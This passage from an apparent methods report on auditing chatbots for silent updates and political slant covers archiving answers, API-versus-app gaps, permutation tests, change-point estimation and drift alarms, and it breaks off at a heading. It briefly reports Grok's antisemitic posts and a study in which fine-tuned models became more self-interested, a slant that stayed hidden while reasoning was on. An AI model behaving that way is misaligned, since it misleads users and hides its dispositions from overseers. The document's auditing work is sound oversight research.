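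Measuring the prompt's effect, though, requires keeping the model the same. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, and The Decoder does not specify which model the reporters combined with which prompt. If they used one model throughout, they measured only the effect of changing the prompt. If they used the model available on each date, the July 11 answers reflect both changes. Running both prompts on both models would separate the two effects. For example, again with invented numbers, Grok 3 might score 4.0 on a left–right scale with the old prompt and 5.0 with the new one, while Grok 4 scores 4.5 and 5.5. The new prompt then adds 1.0 and the new model 0.5, so the public would have seen a move of 1.5.

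Other parts of the old service cannot be recovered. The API may no longer offer the weights that Grok had in May, even under the same model name. Grok on X could also read that day's posts and news. A replay without live search omits this material, and turning search on adds posts and news from the wrong month. Some prompt lines also have little effect unless search is on. For example, the July 15 instruction not to base answers on Musk's stated beliefs, which Willison quoted, might seem to have almost no effect in a replay without search, because Grok could not look up Musk's posts.

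The survey questions also lack the setting in which Grok behaved worst. xAI partly blamed the antisemitic posts on an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering (quoted in Willison, 2025). A survey question sent through the API has no angry post for Grok to reflect, so the Times design would probably miss much of this effect even with the complete prompt. The published prompt may not be complete, either. MS NOW noted at the time that xAI could have changed Grok privately as well.

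A reconstruction cannot date an onset independently either. Each recreated version begins on the day of a prompt change, so any difference between versions will always fall on such a day. The Times results are good evidence that the prompts could change Grok's answers, but showing that its answers on X changed on July 11 requires the answers it posted there.

### The gap between the API and the app

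The Times questioned Grok through the API to learn about the Grok that people use on X. This is risky because other companies' chatbots have performed differently in the API and the chat interface. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces (2026)* compared seven systems on nine standard tests. All seven were less accurate on average in the chat interface, by 3.4 percentage points overall, and the two rankings of the systems agreed only partly (a correlation of 0.52). On one test of common-sense reasoning, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API than in the chat interface, while two different model versions, both tested through the API, were only 9 points apart. Switching between the API and the chat interface partway through a series can therefore change the results more than a new model would.

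Behaviour and sources also differ between the API and the consumer interface. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion (2026)*, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE (2026)* asked for product recommendations and found that Gemini displayed 661 different websites through the API and 376 in its consumer interface. These comparisons don't show what causes the gaps, since the two can differ in model settings and other components.

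The gap between Grok's API and website ratings changed over time, which makes it harder to correct than a constant one. In November 2025, Scarso and colleagues got an average rating of 74.8 for the gene-pool passage from Grok 4.1 Fast through the API and 71.7 on the website, so a researcher could reasonably have decided to use only the API from then on. In February 2026, the API still gave 75.0, but the website's average had fallen to 5.5.

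The 5.5 is the average of 15 website answers, of which 13 were bare zeros and the other two were 40 and 42. In one run the model answered 40 and then added a 0. This seems to be a breakdown, as Scarso and colleagues interpret it, rather than a considered rejection of the passage, because the website's reasoning versions of Grok gave moderate scores and no zeros. If only the average had been kept, it would have looked as if xAI had removed the slant.

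Other models' gaps went in both directions. GPT-4.1 rated the passage 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the website, while Gemini 3 Pro rated it 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the website. Some of the difference may come from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The researchers set it to zero through the API, which website visitors usually can't do.

### When the old model is gone

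A reconstruction is also possible only if the company still offers the old model. Scarso and colleagues could still query Grok 3 through the API in mid-February 2026, but Timoneda later could not rerun it. xAI's repository may still hold the prompts from May to July 2025, but readers who doubt the Times results can no longer check them by running those prompts on Grok 3, the model that preceded Grok 4.

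Timoneda could compare Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 only because the February conversations had been saved. They were saved in full, so GPT-5.5 could score the answers even though its snapshot dates from two months later. But none of the February conversations was with a user who revealed no opinion, so Grok 3's default answer on abortion in that test can't be recovered.

A pinned snapshot only delays this problem, because the provider can withdraw the snapshot too. When a company announces that it will retire a model, the best response is to ask the old and new models the full set of questions on the same days for as long as both are available. The news is then the same for both, so a difference between their answers is much more likely to come from the models.

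### A usable archive

The following procedure draws on the methods of Scarso and colleagues and of Timoneda, and adds safeguards against the problems above.

1. Fix the wording of every question and follow-up, and the apparent user, before starting. New questions can join later, but the old ones must not change. Include control questions that a slant should not affect. Scarso and colleagues used a textbook statement about natural selection and a refuted one about inheritance, and every model rated both correctly in every round, so the odd ratings of the main passage did not come from general incompetence.

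2. Set a schedule that does not depend on the news, and ask the questions in random order. Scarso and colleagues repeated each one 20 to 30 times per round through the API. Extra rounds after a scandal are useful, but label them separately, because they oversample the days on which people already suspect a change.

3. Question both the app and the company's own API. Scarso and colleagues gave up on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, after its results differed from the companies' own by up to 10 points. On the websites they used two accounts in different browsers, cleared the cache between sessions and opened a new chat for every run.

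4. Save all the settings with each answer, including the system prompt sent, the temperature, the length limit, the type of account, the language and the country. If the provider's defaults apply, record that too.

5. Record the model name requested and the version string that the API returns, or the name that the app displays. A name is weak proof of which model answered, but a change in the name is worth knowing about.

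6. Record whether live search was on, off or left to the chatbot, and save any visible search queries and cited links.

7. Keep the raw text of every reply, including refusals, error messages and blanks. For the app, add a screenshot of the whole conversation as a backup.

8. Give each day's file a timestamp that others can verify. One way is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and publish it on a site whose clock the analyst doesn't control. Timoneda registered the study's plan on Zenodo, a public research archive, before collecting the main data, and the same site could hold the hashes. A hash proves that the file existed by that date, but not that the answers are genuine or that the analyst kept all of them. Publishing the schedule in advance and having a second team collect answers independently make invention and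 selective saving much harder. On X, a post's identification number contains its time of creation, so asking Grok in public provides an outside timestamp as well. *Fact-check?* used these numbers to find 61 replies that had apparently preceded their questions or had a recorded time more than five seconds off. Save the reply's text at once, because the post may not be there the next day.

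## Telling a real change from random variation

Two batches of saved answers will almost always differ somewhat, even if the company changed nothing in between. To judge whether the chatbot changed, an analyst needs to know how much its answers vary while it stays the same.

### Why identical questions get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula for this conversion, known as softmax:

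*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and *T* is the temperature. Suppose, with invented scores, that a chatbot has written "The biggest threat is" and the next word can only be "misinformation", with a score of 2, or "infertility", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "misinformation" 73 percent of the time and "infertility" 27 percent. At 0.5, it picks them 88 and 12 percent of the time. A company that raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1 would more than double the share of answers about infertility without changing the model's scores.

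Even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the token with the highest score, answers still vary because the scores shift slightly between identical requests. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who consider the main cause to be changes in server load, which change the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", where rounding can change the next word from "eggs" to "butter". The rest of the recipe may then differ too, because each new word depends on the ones before it.

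Answers can also vary with the hardware. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), answers at temperature zero varied with the type and number of processors, and a more precise number format nearly removed the variation. An outsider can't choose the hardware or the number format. Temperature zero is also a poor setting for measuring a slant. If the probability of the owner's preferred word rises from 49 to 51 percent, the answer flips, but if it rises from 51 to 95 percent, the answer stays the same. Asking the question repeatedly at the product's usual temperature shows how large each change is.

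The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell by about 33 points, from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, when the question included a one-sentence instruction to think step by step, but by only about 9 points, from 59.6 to 51.0 percent, when it didn't.

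The order of questions matters if they share a conversation, because the model reads the earlier exchanges before it answers. A question about SpaceX could affect the next answer about government spending. Starting a new chat for every question prevents this, and randomizing the order at least keeps the effect from being confined to one period.

### How many answers are enough

Suppose a chatbot favours its owner in 60 percent of the saved answers before a certain date and in 75 percent after it. For *n* independent answers in each period, the standard error of this 15-point gap (its typical random error) is

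√(0.60 · 0.40 / *n* + 0.75 · 0.25 / *n*)

The table gives the result for three sample sizes. Its last column is the power, the chance that a test detects a true change of 15 points. The test uses a 5 percent significance level, so it would give a false positive in 5 percent of comparisons if nothing had changed.

| Answers per period | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
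| 20 | 14.6 points | 1.0 | about 17% |
| 150 | 5.3 points | 2.8 | about 80% |
| 200 | 4.6 points | 3.2 | about 90% |

If 12 of a chatbot's 20 answers favour its owner in one period and 15 of 20 do in another, the gap is 15 percentage points. A chatbot that favoured its owner 67.5 percent of the time throughout would produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, in about 40 percent of such comparisons. With 200 answers per period, it would do so fewer than two times in a thousand.

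Small changes take many more answers to detect than large ones. Detecting a rise from 60 to 65 percent with 80 percent power takes about 1,470 answers per period, about ten times as many as detecting a rise from 60 to 75 percent.

The same arithmetic limits what an analyst can conclude from finding no change. If a chatbot favours its owner in 12 of 20 answers both before and after an update, a 90 percent confidence interval for the change still runs from about −25 to +25 points, so "We found no slant" would be a misleading summary. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports such a range with every negative finding, along with the smallest change the measurement could detect with 80 percent power. That minimum is 2.8 standard errors, which is why 150 answers suffice in the table.

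### Why repeats of ten questions say little about others

The 150 answers in this calculation have to be independent. Fifteen answers to each of ten questions are not independent if the analyst wants to generalize about how the chatbot treats its owner.

In an extreme case, an update might leave the answers to eight of the ten questions unchanged and raise the favourable share by 75 points on the other two, for an average rise of 15 points. After a thousand repeats of each question, the analyst can be certain that the chatbot changed on those two. But the ten individual changes vary so much that their average has a standard error of 10 points as an estimate of the change on questions that weren't asked. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −8 to 38 points, and the analyst can narrow it only by adding questions, not by repeating the same ten.

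Rewording a question adds less information than asking a new one. Kaplan trained two small open models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether they had also become more self-interested, for instance by accepting more resources than a task required. He worded each of 30 questions in six ways, making 180 prompts. But answers to paraphrases tend to agree, which raised the variance of some comparisons up to threefold. At worst, the 180 prompts were equivalent to only about 60 independent ones. To account for this in his confidence intervals, Kaplan repeatedly drew 30 questions at random with replacement, kept all the answers to each question together, and recalculated the change each time.

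With 30 questions, Kaplan could detect a change of about 3 points in a model that gave the unselfish answer 95 percent of the time. In models with more varied answers, the smallest change he could detect was about 6.5 to 11 points, and he estimates that detecting a 5-point change would take 50 to 140 questions. Smaller changes are therefore easier to detect on questions with nearly unanimous answers, but these questions leave little room for movement in one direction, since a chatbot that already favours its owner in 97 percent of answers cannot become much more favourable.

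The New York Times reconstruction of Grok's old prompts collected thousands of answers, but to only 41 questions. The answers are very strong evidence of how Grok's responses to those questions changed, but weaker evidence of a general move to the right. If "more than half" of the questions moving right means 21 and "about a third" moving left means 14, coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The count of questions alone would therefore not persuade a sceptic, though it ignores how far each answer moved, and the rightward moves may have been larger.

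Choosing questions because they have already shown a change tends to exaggerate the change. In a small preliminary run, Kaplan found that the share of unselfish answers fell by about 18 points. When he tested again with new questions on the same trait, it fell by 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal, because the first result stood out partly by luck. The same applies to the famous question about the biggest threat to Western civilization.

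### A test that compares whole answers

So far every answer has counted simply as favourable or unfavourable. That loses a lot of information, since a chatbot can change its emphasis while keeping the same conclusion. Levin and colleagues (2025) devised a test of whole texts, Prompt Detective, for finding out whether an AI service runs on a particular system prompt. Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett of Columbia University adapted it in *Don't Change My View* to look for ideological steering. As they describe it, the test goes like this:

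1. **Sample.** Ask each of *n* questions *k* times in the first period and *k* times in the second.
2. **Embed.** Use a separate language model to turn every answer into a vector, a long list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Average.** Calculate the mean vector for each period.
4. **Compare.** Calculate the cosine similarity of the two means, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and smaller if they diverge.
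5. **Shuffle.** For each question, pool its 2*k* answers, deal them at random into two new groups of *k*, and recalculate the similarity. Repeat many times.
6. **Count.** The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which the two groups were at least as dissimilar as the real periods. If it falls below 0.05, report a change.

The shuffles show how large a difference between the "before" and "after" answers can arise by chance. If the date made no difference, the real division should look like any other division of the same answers.

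Suppose Grok is asked the same question six times and answers "polarization" three times before an update and "low fertility" three times after it. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two groups of three, and two of them separate the answers completely, so the *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even a complete reversal therefore cannot reach the 5 percent level with three answers on each side. With four on each side, there are 70 possible divisions and the *p*-value is about 0.03. The pair of answers from July 10 and 11 has only one on each side, so both possible divisions are equally extreme and the *p*-value is 1.

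Shuffling within each question matters because an answer about taxes differs far more from an answer about schools than from another answer about taxes. If answers were shuffled across questions, one random group might get most of the tax answers and the other most of the school answers. The groups would then often look very different, and a real change would be harder to notice.

To test the method, Kröger and Barkett compared answers under a neutral system prompt with answers under a biased version of it, and included control pairs with identical prompts. One set of biased prompts gave the model a religious worldview. Another made it sympathetic to a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that NASA staged the moon landing, and told it to let this belief show only indirectly. The questions were general, for example about the role of government in economic inequality, and never mentioned the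 theory.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious worldview | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious worldview | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.95 |
| Religious worldview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 0.98 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 1.00 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.99 |
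| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 0.98 |
| Edited Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 1.00 |

These are impressive results for a test with five questions per experiment. The test gave false alarms in 5 of 196 control pairs, which is within the 5 percent that the threshold allows.

The Grok result deserves some caution because the 37 successes are repeated detections of one heavily rewritten prompt. One new line told Grok to prioritize "traditional values" and "Judeo-Christian ethics", and several existing lines gained conservative wording. Some of xAI's real prompt changes in July 2025 were much shorter, and the experiment doesn't show how often the test would catch a single added sentence.

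### What an alarm means

The test detects any consistent difference in the text, however trivial. Kröger and Barkett report that Levin and colleagues detected shifts caused even by spelling mistakes in a system prompt. An instruction to write shorter paragraphs could presumably do the same. An alarm therefore shows that something changed, but not that the chatbot now favours its owner.

A simple remedy is to repeat the shuffles with slant scores, replacing the similarity of the mean vectors with the difference between the two periods' average scores and keeping everything else the same. If the first test detects a change and the second does not, the change may be in style rather than slant, or the scores may be too coarse to reflect it.

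Kröger and Barkett tried the test only on changes to the system prompt. Because it uses only the answers, it should in principle also detect post-training or a switch to another model, but its accuracy for those changes is unknown. They also collected the second batch immediately after the first, while an analyst comparing June with July has to allow for new hardware and, if live search is on, different news.

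The analyst must fix the dividing date before seeing the answers, because trying many dates and keeping the best one makes the *p*-value far too small. Estimating an unknown date requires other methods.

Repeating the test over time creates a similar problem. Testing a chatbot that never changed once a week at the 5 percent level would give an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and a 93 percent chance of at least one. Continuous monitoring can involve many more comparisons. Chauvin and colleagues, who used a cheaper test on the probabilities of a single token, queried 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months.

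Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, faced the same problem when they compared texts on many features at once, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. One method they describe is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 52 weekly tests, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.00096. Detecting the change from 60 to 75 percent then takes about 325 answers per period instead of 150.

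The stricter threshold also requires more shuffles. Kröger and Barkett's formula can return a *p*-value of exactly zero when no shuffle matches the real difference, which overstates the evidence. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) instead uses (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of shuffles and *b* is the number with a result at least as extreme as the real one. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest *p*-value this formula can give is 1/1,001, or about 0.000999. That is just above the threshold for 52 tests, so the test could never detect a change in the chatbot, however large.

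The Bonferroni correction works best when one topic changes a lot. If a chatbot shifts slightly on many topics, Fisher's method is more sensitive. It adds up the logarithms of the separate *p*-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom for each test. Four independent topics with *p*-values of 0.10 would all be above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125, but their combined *p*-value is about 0.018.

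### Testing a version against itself

These calculations rest on assumptions about the noise. The most direct check of those assumptions is a null test, which compares two batches of answers from the same version of the chatbot. The true difference is zero, so any difference that appears is noise.

In an early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and found that 27 percent of the answers had changed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8 percent of the answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version. Without this null test, a reader could not have known whether the 27 percent exceeded random variation. They used a temperature of 0.1, so repeat runs would probably have differed more at a consumer app's settings.

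But a count of changed answers doesn't show their direction, so the 27 percent could include equal numbers of moves to the left and to the right. GPT-4's largest change in the same survey was in the share of questions it answered at all, which fell from 97.6 to 22.1 percent. Chen and colleagues also compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered under separate names, so their results show how much a new version can differ from an old one, but are not evidence about silent updates under one name.

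Kaplan routinely ran the null test, having each of 40 model set-ups answer every question twice. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, the 5 percent expected by chance. If ten had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow, perhaps because the calculation treated paraphrases as independent questions. The test also helped him find the sources of the noise. The language model that scored the answers accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability, and the tested models' own randomness accounted for most of the rest, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge. Slant may be harder to score than self-interest, so analysts should check whether the judge also adds little noise on their own questions.

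The two runs in a null test should be as far apart in time as the periods in the real comparison. Two batches from the same afternoon share the same servers and much of the same load, so they can make the chatbot look steadier than it is from month to month. In Kaplan's experiments, the same unmodified model gave readings up to about 3 points apart on different servers. That is no more than the typical gap between two runs, and the difference was indistinguishable from noise when he excluded replies that took no position. But a real difference between servers would not shrink with more answers, so it makes sense to distrust very small changes even when the sample is huge.

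An analyst can measure random variation in a pinned snapshot by repeating the questions several weeks apart. In the consumer app, however, a silent update may fall between the runs. Splitting one day's answers at random and comparing the groups gives a lower limit for the noise. Comparing several weeks without a known update gives a more realistic figure, though an unnoticed change may inflate it.

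Even a chatbot that passes the null test can have a hidden slant, as Kaplan found with a small model that can reason step by step before it answers. The model was trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, it gave unselfish answers almost as often as a version trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, the gap was 30 points. A company that shortens its chatbot's reasoning to save money could therefore expose a slant that training introduced weeks earlier. The answers would change that day even though the weights and the system prompt had not. Kaplan tested only one model with a reasoning mode, and not on political questions, so the effect may be smaller in commercial chatbots, but it is still a good reason to save the reasoning setting with every answer.

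## Estimating when the change happened

Comparing answers from before and after a date works only if the analyst already has a date to test. To find an onset from the answers alone, the analyst must estimate the change point, the moment in a series of measurements after which the values follow a different distribution. Economists developed much of the method for series such as economic growth. *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1995) suggests comparing an estimated change point with the date a policy took effect. An analyst can compare the estimated onset of a slant with the date of a model update in the same way.

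### Scanning the candidate days

In the simplest case, a chatbot gives slanted answers at one constant rate up to some unknown day and at another constant rate from then on. The analyst tries each day in turn as the first day of the new rate and calculates how well that choice fits the answers. For a candidate day *d*, the fit is the log-likelihood:

ℓ(*d*) = *S*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*N*₁ − *S*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *S*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*N*₂ − *S*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂)

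Here *N*₁ is the number of answers before day *d*, *S*₁ is how many of those are slanted, and *p*₁ is the share *S*₁/*N*₁. The symbols with a 2 stand for the same quantities from day *d* on. The day with the highest ℓ is the best estimate of when the change happened.

Other days may fit almost as well, so the analyst also calculates each day's likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the highest ℓ and that day's ℓ. *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks* (Eo and Morley, 2015) shows that the days with a statistic of at most 7.35, or −2 ln(1 − √0.95), form a 95 percent confidence set for the date of the change.

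Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot 100 questions a day for ten days and gets these invented results:

| Day | Slanted answers out of 100 | Likelihood ratio statistic if the new rate began that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | – |
| 2 | 57 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 63 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 59 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 66 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 73 | 0 |
| 7 | 78 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 74 | 13.2 |
| 9 | 71 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 77 | 16.3 |

The best estimate is day 6, with a confidence set of days 5 to 7. Day 5 is in the set because its 66 slanted answers could be a high result at the old rate or a low one at the new rate.

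The scan always returns a best day, even for a chatbot that never changed, so the analyst first has to test whether there was a change. One way is to shuffle the days many times, repeat the scan on each shuffled series, and count how often it finds a split at least as good as the original. An ordinary before-and-after test isn't valid here because it needs a date fixed in advance.

### How precise the date can be

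A formula based on the work of the econometrician Jushan Bai predicts the precision before anyone collects an answer. Bai (1997), in *Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models*, derived the large-sample distribution of the estimated date. Eo and Morley give the length of the resulting 95 percent interval as about 22 times the variance of the noise divided by the square of the shift. On each side of the estimate, that is

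11 × variance / shift²

Suppose the true share of slanted answers rises from 60 to 75 percent and the analyst collects 20 independent answers a day. The variance of a day's share is 0.60 · 0.40 / 20 = 0.0120 before the change and 0.75 · 0.25 / 20 = 0.0094 after it, or about 0.0107 on average. The squared shift is 0.15² = 0.0225. The formula gives 5.2 days, which rounds up to six days on either side of the estimated date. With 100 answers a day, it gives just over one day, which rounds up to two.

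The size of the shift matters more than the number of answers, because the formula squares the shift. If the share rises only from 60 to 65 percent, then with 20 answers a day the interval extends about 52 days on either side of the estimated date.

Continuing the series for another year would hardly improve the estimated date. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, the error in that date, counted in days, does not shrink towards zero as the series grows. Answers from long before or after the change help to establish the two rates, but only those from days close to it help to determine when the rate changed. An analyst who expects an update should therefore ask more questions per day around that time.

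Bai's formula is an approximation for long series. Eo and Morley report that in small samples its intervals contain the true date less often than they should, even for moderately large shifts. In simulations, their likelihood sets contained the true date at closer to the intended rate and were shorter. In simulated series of 500 observations with a shift about as large as the noise, both methods captured the true date 97 percent of the time, but Bai's intervals spanned about 23 observations on average and the likelihood sets about 14. In the example with 20 answers a day, the expected total length is about ten days with Bai's intervals and about six with likelihood sets.

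*A comparison of alternative methods to construct confidence intervals for the estimate* (Chang and Perron, 2015) found that Elliott and Müller's method came closest to the stated coverage. However, its intervals could span almost the whole series when each day's noise resembled the previous day's. For a chatbot series, the likelihood set seems the best default, with a simulation to check its coverage at the planned sample size.

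These intervals are measured in observations, which correspond to days only if the analyst asks every day. Collecting twenty answers once a week would give an interval of six weeks on either side. Asking the whole week's quota of 140 questions every Sunday would reduce this to one week. More answers per round wouldn't narrow it further, because a change between two Sundays could have happened on any day between them.

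### Live alarms

A scan looks back over a finished series. An analyst who wants to notice a change as it happens, perhaps to start saving more answers, needs an alarm. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general design. The alarm updates a statistic after every observation and goes off the first time the statistic crosses a threshold. The classic example is CUSUM (cumulative sum), from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page.

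To watch for a rise from 60 to 75 percent, the analyst can take the midpoint, 67.5, as a reference value. Each day's running sum is

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 67.5)

where *x*ₜ is that day's percentage of slanted answers. At the old rate most days fall below the reference, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At the new rate most days add to it. In the ten-day example the sum stays at zero through day 5 and then reaches 5.5, 16 and 22.5. With a threshold of 20, the alarm comes on day 8.

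The analyst should record day 6 as the onset, not day 8, because the sum was last at zero on day 5. A likelihood scan of the saved answers would give the same estimate with a confidence set. A news report that a monitor "detected a shift on Tuesday" gives the date of the alarm, which may be of little help in estimating when the shift began.

A lower threshold detects a change sooner but produces more false alarms. With 20 answers a day, a threshold of 30 points would produce a false alarm roughly once a year and would detect a real rise from 60 to 75 percent in about five days. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) call the average time before a false alarm the average run length, and the average time taken to detect a real change the expected detection delay.

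They also warn that the usual false-alarm guarantee fails when the analyst chooses what to monitor after seeing the data. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by treating monitoring as a series of bets. Before each observation, the monitor uses the earlier ones to bet on a feature, such as a more hostile tone. It gains if the new observation shows more of that feature than the pre-change average. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can expect to profit, so a large accumulated gain is evidence of a change. In the ideal version, an alarm threshold of 365 guarantees at least 365 observations on average before a false alarm.

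In practice, the monitor has to estimate the pre-change average from a separate set of earlier examples. As few as 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in the researchers' experiments on text and image data, which included records from a clinical note-taking system. That number would need to be tested on political answers before anyone relied on it for them.

### Steps, drifts and reversals

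The scan assumes a step, a sudden and lasting change from one rate to another. It will also return a date for other kinds of change, but that date may not mean much. Suppose the share of slanted answers stays at 60 percent for 30 days, climbs steadily to 75 percent over the next 30, and stays there for 30 more. The best-fitting step is around day 45, halfway through the climb and about 15 days after it began.

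A drift can have an ordinary cause, such as a company sending a growing share of users to a new model. It can also appear when an analyst averages several topics that changed on different days. Examining topics and accounts separately may reveal abrupt changes that look gradual in the average.

In a brief reversal, the answers change and then change back. A single step fits this pattern badly because the days after the episode resemble the days before it. Tests for one change also have little power when there are several, according to the University of Washington notes. To look for two changes, Bai and Perron's method tries every way of cutting the series into three parts and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared deviations. A 60-day series can be cut in 1,711 ways, which a computer can check almost instantly.

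A model with more changes always fits at least as well as one with fewer, so the analyst needs to penalize each extra change. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common choice, applies a penalty that grows with the number of parameters and the length of the series. The analyst can use it to compare models with one step, two steps or a steady drift. If these fit about equally well, the analyst should report the period over which the answers changed without claiming to know the shape of the change.

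An analyst collecting only 20 answers a day would have had little chance of telling apart xAI's four updates to Grok in July 2025, because the range of possible dates for a single 15-point step would have included several of them.

### Searching many topics

An analyst with answers on 20 topics might scan each one for a change. As with repeated weekly tests, each scan adds another chance of a false alarm. If the topics are independent and each scan has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false change is 64 percent. A false change is especially easy to believe when it falls near a known update, so the analyst should report how many topics were scanned, not only the one whose change matched an update.

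If one update affected all the topics, it is better to estimate a single date from them together. *Common breaks in means and in variances for panel data* (2010) develops confidence intervals for a change that many series share. In the likelihood version, the analyst calculates ℓ for each topic and adds up the values for each candidate day. Each topic keeps its own rates before and after the change.

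This also works when topics move in opposite directions, as Grok's did in July 2025, because adding the likelihoods preserves the evidence from both. If ten topics each shift by 15 points in either direction, and the analyst collects 20 answers a day on each, Bai's formula gives an interval of about one day on either side. That calculation assumes the topics' noise is independent, which may not be true if busy servers or news events affect all the answers at once.

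### Unexplained steps during an election

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, collected the kind of record these methods need. They queried 12 models almost daily from July through November 2024. Their 573 handwritten questions covered candidates, issues, election integrity and possible outcomes. They used 22 variations of each question, for a total of 12,606 prompts. Some variations added information about the user, such as "I am a Democrat", and others added instructions.

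The researchers separated questions whose answers might reasonably change with the campaign from questions whose answers should stay much the same. A change in answers to the second group probably comes from the model or the service around it. The distinction is stronger for the models that had no internet access, because their answers cannot reflect the previous day's debate unless someone updates the model.

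Cen and colleagues compared the meanings of the answers over time and found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. Some coincided with announced model updates, and others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. The researchers suggest that developers may sometimes have adjusted their safeguards in response to a debate or scandal, though they did not trace any shift to a specific cause.

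If this is right, an election event can be connected to a change in a chatbot's answers even when the chatbot cannot read the news. The findings show that a list of announced updates can miss real changes, but not how many of the unexplained steps involved political slant, because comparing whole answers also picks up changes in wording and caution. Vasilyev (2026) reports in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* that a later 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues found a small drift to the right in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often coinciding with new releases.

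### Thirty days of consumer chatbots

Vasilyev's own study used the public chat interfaces. Every day from September 13 to October 12, 2026, he gave two prompts to five chatbot configurations: Mistral's Vibe, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. One prompt listed 40 actions by the last four US administrations and asked the chatbot to score each action's effect on the American population over 50 years, on a scale from −5 to +5. The other asked for scores from 1 to 5 on 15 hypothetical reforms. The chatbots gave a confidence rating and a short comment with each score.

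He ran each prompt twice in a row every day, each time in a new temporary chat. This produced 600 runs and 16,500 judgments. The order of the items changed daily, but both of a day's runs used identical prompts.

The scores were fairly stable across configurations. All five gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones. When two configurations were asked about the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4 percent of the time.

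When the same configuration scored the same action twice in one day, the two scores differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini and by 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes this increase mostly to the new order of the items, since one more day of news could hardly change a judgment about an action taken years earlier. As the interval between scores grew from one day to 25 days, the difference rose by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

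Repeated runs on one day understate the noise between days, so using them in the formula above makes the interval too short. Suppose, as an invented example, that the share of slanted answers also varies between days with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, for reasons such as question order. With 100 answers a day, the interval for the date of a rise from 60 to 75 percent then grows from two days on either side to five, and even unlimited daily answers would only reduce it to about four. Asking the questions in several random orders each day would remove some of this variation. If high days also tend to follow high days, the interval widens further, and it triples when half of each day's deviation carries over to the next.

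Vasilyev identified three changes in the services during the month.

#### Claude Sonnet 5

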